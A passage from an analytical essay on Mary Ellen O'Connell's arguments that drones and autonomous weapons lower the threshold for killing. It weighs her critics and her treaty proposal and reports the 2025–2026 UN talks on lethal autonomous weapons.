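Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown and former Pentagon official, has pointed out that cruise missiles, artillery and high-flying bombers could kill from afar before drones could. But attackers using those weapons usually had to choose between safety and accuracy. A bomber crew that flew higher was safer but more likely to miss, and a cruise missile could not wait over a house until its target came home. Drones removed much of that trade-off, which may be why the missile attacks of 1998 were isolated while the drone campaigns lasted for years. Brooks told a Senate committee in 2013 that drones make the drawbacks of lethal force look smaller than they are, so she disputes the claim that drones are new more than the claim that they tempt leaders to use force.

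Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argued that the debate should be about targeted killing, whether by drones or by SEAL teams, rather than about drones themselves. Boyle, another writer on drones, similarly thinks that a broad doctrine of self-defence produced the readiness to kill that critics attribute to the technology. Once a government believes it may kill members of a terrorist group wherever they are, it will look for a way to do it. The spread of drones gives this view some support. About 100 countries now have military drones, though not all are armed, and very few have run a campaign of killings abroad like the American one.

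But doctrine and technology affect different parts of the decision. In the illustration, a broad doctrine puts more targets on the leader's list, while drones make each one easier to attack. In Pakistan, the United States probably needed both a long list and a weapon that made attacks easier to carry out several hundred strikes. This conclusion is weaker than the one O'Connell's abstract suggests, since it treats drones as only one of several causes.

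The philosopher Bradley Strawser defends drones on different grounds. He argues that armed forces must not expose their own people to unnecessary risk, so it is wrong to send a crewed aircraft when a drone can do the job as well. This is a good argument about how to carry out an operation that is already justified, but it does not show that a leader with drones will order only justified operations. O'Connell could accept Strawser's principle for the battlefield in Afghanistan and still think that drones led presidents to kill people elsewhere whom they should have left alone.

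Ezio Di Nucci, also a philosopher, questions whether a lower threshold is bad at all. Leaders sometimes fail to use force when they should, for instance to stop a massacre, because they won't risk their own soldiers. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu similarly argue that drones could make humanitarian interventions easier to start. Whether the five additional strikes in the illustration are a loss or a gain then depends on who the targets are. This is a gap in O'Connell's argument if it is only about inhibition. Her legal standard fills the gap for those who accept that standard, because she considers most of the additional strikes she complains of unlawful.

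There is little evidence so far that drones encourage humanitarian intervention. The United States has used them mainly against suspected terrorists and insurgents, and participants in Walsh and Schulzke's 2015 study preferred crewed aircraft only for humanitarian intervention.

Michael Walzer, perhaps the best-known living theorist of just war, thinks targeted killing can be justified, but he shares O'Connell's worry that drones tempt governments to use force. In a 2013 essay he warned that the technology is so good that governments will probably keep relaxing their criteria for using it, and may come to count people as enemies just because they can reach them. Bush's decision in 2008 to allow strikes on people who merely behaved like militants fits that prediction. It came more than six years after the first drone strikes, which suggests that the temptation may grow with use.

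## How the argument carries over to autonomous weapons

In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), O'Connell extends her argument from drones to autonomous weapons in two sentences. She writes that it is already too easy to kill with robots, citing "Seductive Drones", and then that giving the decision entirely to a computer program "will truly lower the barrier". The second claim is a prediction, because people had used drones for a decade but, in her view, no state yet fully possessed autonomous weapons.

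Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. O'Connell takes this definition from a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012. It includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without a further order. In a looser sense such weapons are ancient, since the victim triggers a camouflaged pit or a spring gun while the person who set it is elsewhere. Some modern systems come close to the stricter definition, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, which can find, track and fire at a target by itself.

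### Conscience, guilt and timing

O'Connell first argues that a soldier or president with the legal right to kill must still judge whether killing is necessary, and that this judgement is moral as well as legal. In rare cases, she adds, conscience may require defying the law. The decision therefore needs a person with a conscience. It also needs someone a court can punish, because the law holds people responsible for killing only if they had a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), which a computer does not have. She expects rules on the use of force to lose importance if nobody is held responsible for breaking them.

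O'Connell therefore requires that a human being make any decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Someone watching at that time might see that the target is trying to surrender, which an engineer who programmed the weapon months earlier could not have known.

O'Connell's case against autonomous weapons rests more on accountability than on conscience. She thinks conscience, common sense and intuition are probably impossible to program, but even if scientists succeeded, she would not let a machine decide to kill, because it could not be held accountable. Responsibility would have to fall on the people who deployed it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force. A court could presumably convict an officer who released an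 autonomous weapon over a crowded market. The harder case is an officer who took every reasonable precaution but whose weapon still killed the wrong person.

A human decision does not guarantee accountability either. People decided on every drone strike in Pakistan that O'Connell considers unlawful, and no American official has stood trial for one. Requiring a person to decide close to the time of the attack is useful because it ensures that there is somebody to prosecute, but states still have to be willing to prosecute them.

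### The proposed treaty

O'Connell wants states to negotiate a treaty against "removing humans too far from the 'kill chain'". She sets no limit in minutes, but suggests that the required time might depend on the target, with more for a single enemy fighter and less for a squadron of attack drones.

Her rule applies to offensive weapons. Defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which Israel uses to shoot down incoming rockets, could arguably be more automatic, provided they operate on the state's own territory or the high seas. This makes sense for a system that has only seconds to destroy a rocket. But an automatic gun guarding a border is also defensive and on home territory, and it kills people. O'Connell's reasons for wanting a conscience behind each killing apply fully to the gun, so it would fit her argument better to distinguish weapons by whether they target people or objects than by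 whether they are offensive or defensive.

O'Connell's proposed ban on autonomous killing would also affect older weapons. A land mine's victim sets it off, and she hopes the ban would lead states outside the 1997 land mine treaty to consider themselves bound by its prohibition. A person decides to launch an intercontinental ballistic missile, but apparently nobody can stop it during the many minutes before it lands, so she thinks states might have to refit these missiles with a way to abort the strike.

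This makes her norm much wider than a ban on machines that choose their own targets. Under it, a cruise missile that flies for an hour towards a building is also a questionable weapon, even though a person chose the building before launch. A missile from a Reaper drone usually lands within a minute of the crew's decision, and the crew can sometimes steer it away at the last moment. Judged by how soon the strike follows the decision, the armed drone is one of the better weapons now in use.

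Richard Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, objected that states cannot write a treaty about a technology that is not yet in use. O'Connell answers that they banned blinding laser weapons before anyone fielded them. She also cites the UN's declaration on human cloning, although it was not binding. She thinks states agree more readily to give up a weapon they do not have. If so, the chance to ban autonomous weapons is passing, because armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

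### Machines that might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whose research the US Army helped to fund, believes that software could learn to assess proportionality, recognise surrender and allow for uncertainty. Kenneth Anderson, O'Connell's opponent in the 2010 debate on drones, argued with Matthew Waxman that robots will make more accurate life-and-death decisions than people, in medicine as well as in war. If they are right, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave decisions about killing to people, who would make more mistakes.

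Other critics of autonomous weapons had argued that no computer could judge necessity because the judgement is subjective. O'Connell points out that people once said something similar about chess, and thinks it "well within the realm of the possible" that computers will do what experienced battlefield lawyers do now. This concession means that, in her view, a killing could pass every test a lawyer would apply and still be wrong, because nobody with a conscience decided on it.

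Suppose that human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign, and machines making the same attacks would wrongly kill five. Arkin could fairly say that a ban would lead to five more deaths. O'Connell could accept those deaths for the sake of conscience and accountability. Or she could return to her 2011 argument and deny that the number of attacks would stay the same. If commanders with autonomous weapons made three times as many attacks, the machines would wrongly kill fifteen civilians, and a ban would save five lives. The second answer should persuade more people, since it does not require them to value a human decision above the lives of bystanders, but it depends on evidence about how much more often commanders would attack.

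Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of armed conflict, deny that human beings are ever "out of the loop", because people build and program the weapon and decide when and where to release it, even if they sometimes decide earlier than they used to. O'Connell replies that the delay matters because a computer programmed months or years before an attack no longer has meaningful human involvement. She argues that it would be irresponsible to assume that a system of accountability designed around human decisions would keep working.

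Her reply is convincing about a program written a year ago, but less so about a commander who can see a column of enemy tanks and releases a weapon to hunt in that area for twenty minutes. He has decided recently and knows the place, but not which tank the weapon will hit. Whether he has made a near-time decision depends on whether choosing an area and a type of target counts as deciding to kill, and the chapter leaves that question to the negotiators.

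### The 2023 essay

In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell (2023) returns to the contrast between Realism and law from her drone essay. She argues that governments influenced by Realism want the latest weapons and expect the law to give way. Her example is the American justifications for drone strikes outside armed conflict, and she objects to similar attempts to adjust the law for autonomous weapons.

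However, the Pentagon wrote its policy on autonomous weapons early, whereas the public legal defence of drone strikes came late. O'Connell objects that the policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which she thinks weakens a commander's duty to oversee an attack. Her criticism of the standard may be fair, but lawyers who set a weak standard in advance are not excusing something that has already happened.

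O'Connell's legal claim had become stronger by 2023. In the 2014 chapter, she wrote that the case under existing law rested on "inference and analogy" and that the core of the ban would be a new norm. In 2023, she held that autonomous weapons are already unlawful under natural law, meaning moral principles that bind states whatever they agree to, and that a treaty would mainly help to educate people. This answers the objection that a ban is pointless because states will build the weapons anyway, since those states would be breaking the law with or without a treaty. But it will hardly persuade the governments she needs to win over, which think only their own consent can bind them.

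The essay's main new argument is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, because even the programmers of a learning system cannot say how it will reach its decisions (the "black box" problem). O'Connell imagines a weapon sent to attack members of ISIS that "learns" to attack Iranian protesters, because Iran's government calls the protesters terrorists and treats them as such, which makes the data about the two groups look alike. Such a weapon could also start a war. The US government had argued that autonomy may reduce civilian casualties, and O'Connell replies that precision in battle is irrelevant if there was no right to attack in the first place.

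O'Connell is right that the question of starting a war gets too little attention in talks about how weapons behave on the battlefield. Her account of the technology is more doubtful, because she assumes that a weapon's learning can override the limits its programmers set. Engineers can turn off a program's learning before deployment and enforce limits on area and flying time separately. Such a program may still mistake a protester for a fighter, but it cannot override those limits and fly to Iran. Arthur Holland Michel, whom she quotes in support, condemned the "unrestricted employment" of a "completely unpredictable" weapon, a much narrower category than all autonomous weapons.

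O'Connell says autonomous weapons should be ruled out even if engineers solve the black box problem, because machines have no conscience. She compares autonomous killing to the slaughter of cattle by machines, where no human mind attends to each death. She thinks respect for human dignity requires a person to make the decision, and that even a morally impaired person shows the victim more respect than a machine imitating compassion. Many readers will accept the cattle comparison but hesitate over this last claim, since it isn't obvious that a man killed out of hatred has received more respect than one killed by a program.

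The essay improves on the near-time decision in one way, by endorsing four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The person in control must understand the situation around a specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have the power to call the attack off, and have time to think about what it means. In O'Connell's view, requiring this much human involvement amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. A tired officer who approves a computer's suggestion two seconds before impact has made a decision very near the time of death, but he would not meet Sharkey's conditions.

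### What autonomy adds to the drone argument

O'Connell's claim about operators carries over most easily. The evidence that distance weakens a drone operator's inhibition against killing is limited, but an autonomous weapon has no operator at the moment of killing to feel inhibited or to question the strike, as some of Campo's interviewees did. Removing the operator also removes fear and vengefulness as causes of wrongful killing. Someone must still activate the weapon, but that person may never see the people it kills.

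The claim about leaders is harder to extend to autonomous weapons, because drones had already removed the danger to pilots. In the earlier illustration, replacing crewed aircraft with drones lowered the leader's threshold for striking from 8 to 3, which made five more targets worth striking. If autonomy lowered it from 3 to 2, only one more target would be added. A president who could already order a strike in Yemen without risking an American life would gain little at home from removing the crew in Nevada as well.

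Autonomy might matter more for the scale of attacks. Every drone on patrol needs trained people to fly it and watch the screen, and they get exhausted. One officer might release hundreds of autonomous weapons, so a shortage of crews would no longer limit how many attacks a state could make. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that criminal groups and individuals could buy or build some of these weapons. More people would then be able to kill from a distance, and each could make more attacks.

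Speed could change the calculation against stronger enemies. In 2007, the Pentagon official Dyke Weatherington said that remotely controlled aircraft could not fight effectively in air-to-air combat, which would require full autonomy. A capable enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its crew. Against such an enemy, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is a crewed jet, and replacing it would save about as many pilots' lives as replacing jets with drones did over Pakistan. Fear of retaliation would still restrain a leader, since a state with a modern air force has other ways to hit back. But faster weapons leave less time for restraint. People in Lin-Greenberg's wargames reacted calmly to lost drones when they had time to choose a response, and a weapon that returned fire automatically would remove that choice.

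O'Connell's two arguments are also in tension. In 2011 she doubted that someone who kills from a great distance is inhibited enough. The treaty she proposed three years later relies on a human being to supply the conscience a machine lacks, but it does not say how close to the target that person must be. If operators are as detached as she feared, requiring one of them to approve each killing would preserve accountability but do little for restraint. The ban would preserve a real check on killing if drone crews do hesitate, but that would also weaken the case against drones.

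She could reply that a dulled conscience is better than none, and that seems right. But this is a more modest defence of the ban than her language about humanity suggests.

The ban would also leave remotely piloted drones lawful as weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A Reaper whose crew picks out a man and fires at him does not fit that description. An intercontinental missile does not seem to fit it either, so the draft is narrower than O'Connell's norm. The strikes in Pakistan and Yemen would have complied with such a treaty, as would the attack on a boat that O'Connell condemned in September 2025, if a person chose the boat. She would still consider these killings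 illegal under the older rules on the use of force.

This limitation is practical as well as logical. NPR reports that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, by the UN's count, and that people control such weapons for now, though very remotely.

### Where the treaty talks stand

When O'Connell wrote her chapter, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers, had just begun to study autonomous weapons. She borrowed the political scientist Ann Florini's theory that a new norm needs prominent supporters, a good fit with existing rules and favourable circumstances. O'Connell judged in 2013 that the circumstances were not yet favourable, because states were acquiring drones and manufacturers wanted contracts.

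Support has grown a lot since then. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and delegates repeated that call at the meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution encouraging work towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. By August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft.

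The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines.

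The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Early on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some states had rejected the word "negotiate". He expects the process to determine which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding.

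In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute responded by calling on supporters to "take the issue elsewhere". This is roughly how the land mine ban came about. Willing states wrote a treaty that did not need everyone's consent, though the United States and Russia have not joined it. O'Connell had already encouraged supporters to work in other forums as well. She also thought that negotiations alone could help create a customary rule, which can bind states that never sign a treaty. But under the usual understanding of custom, a state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by it, and the United States and Russia have been objecting.
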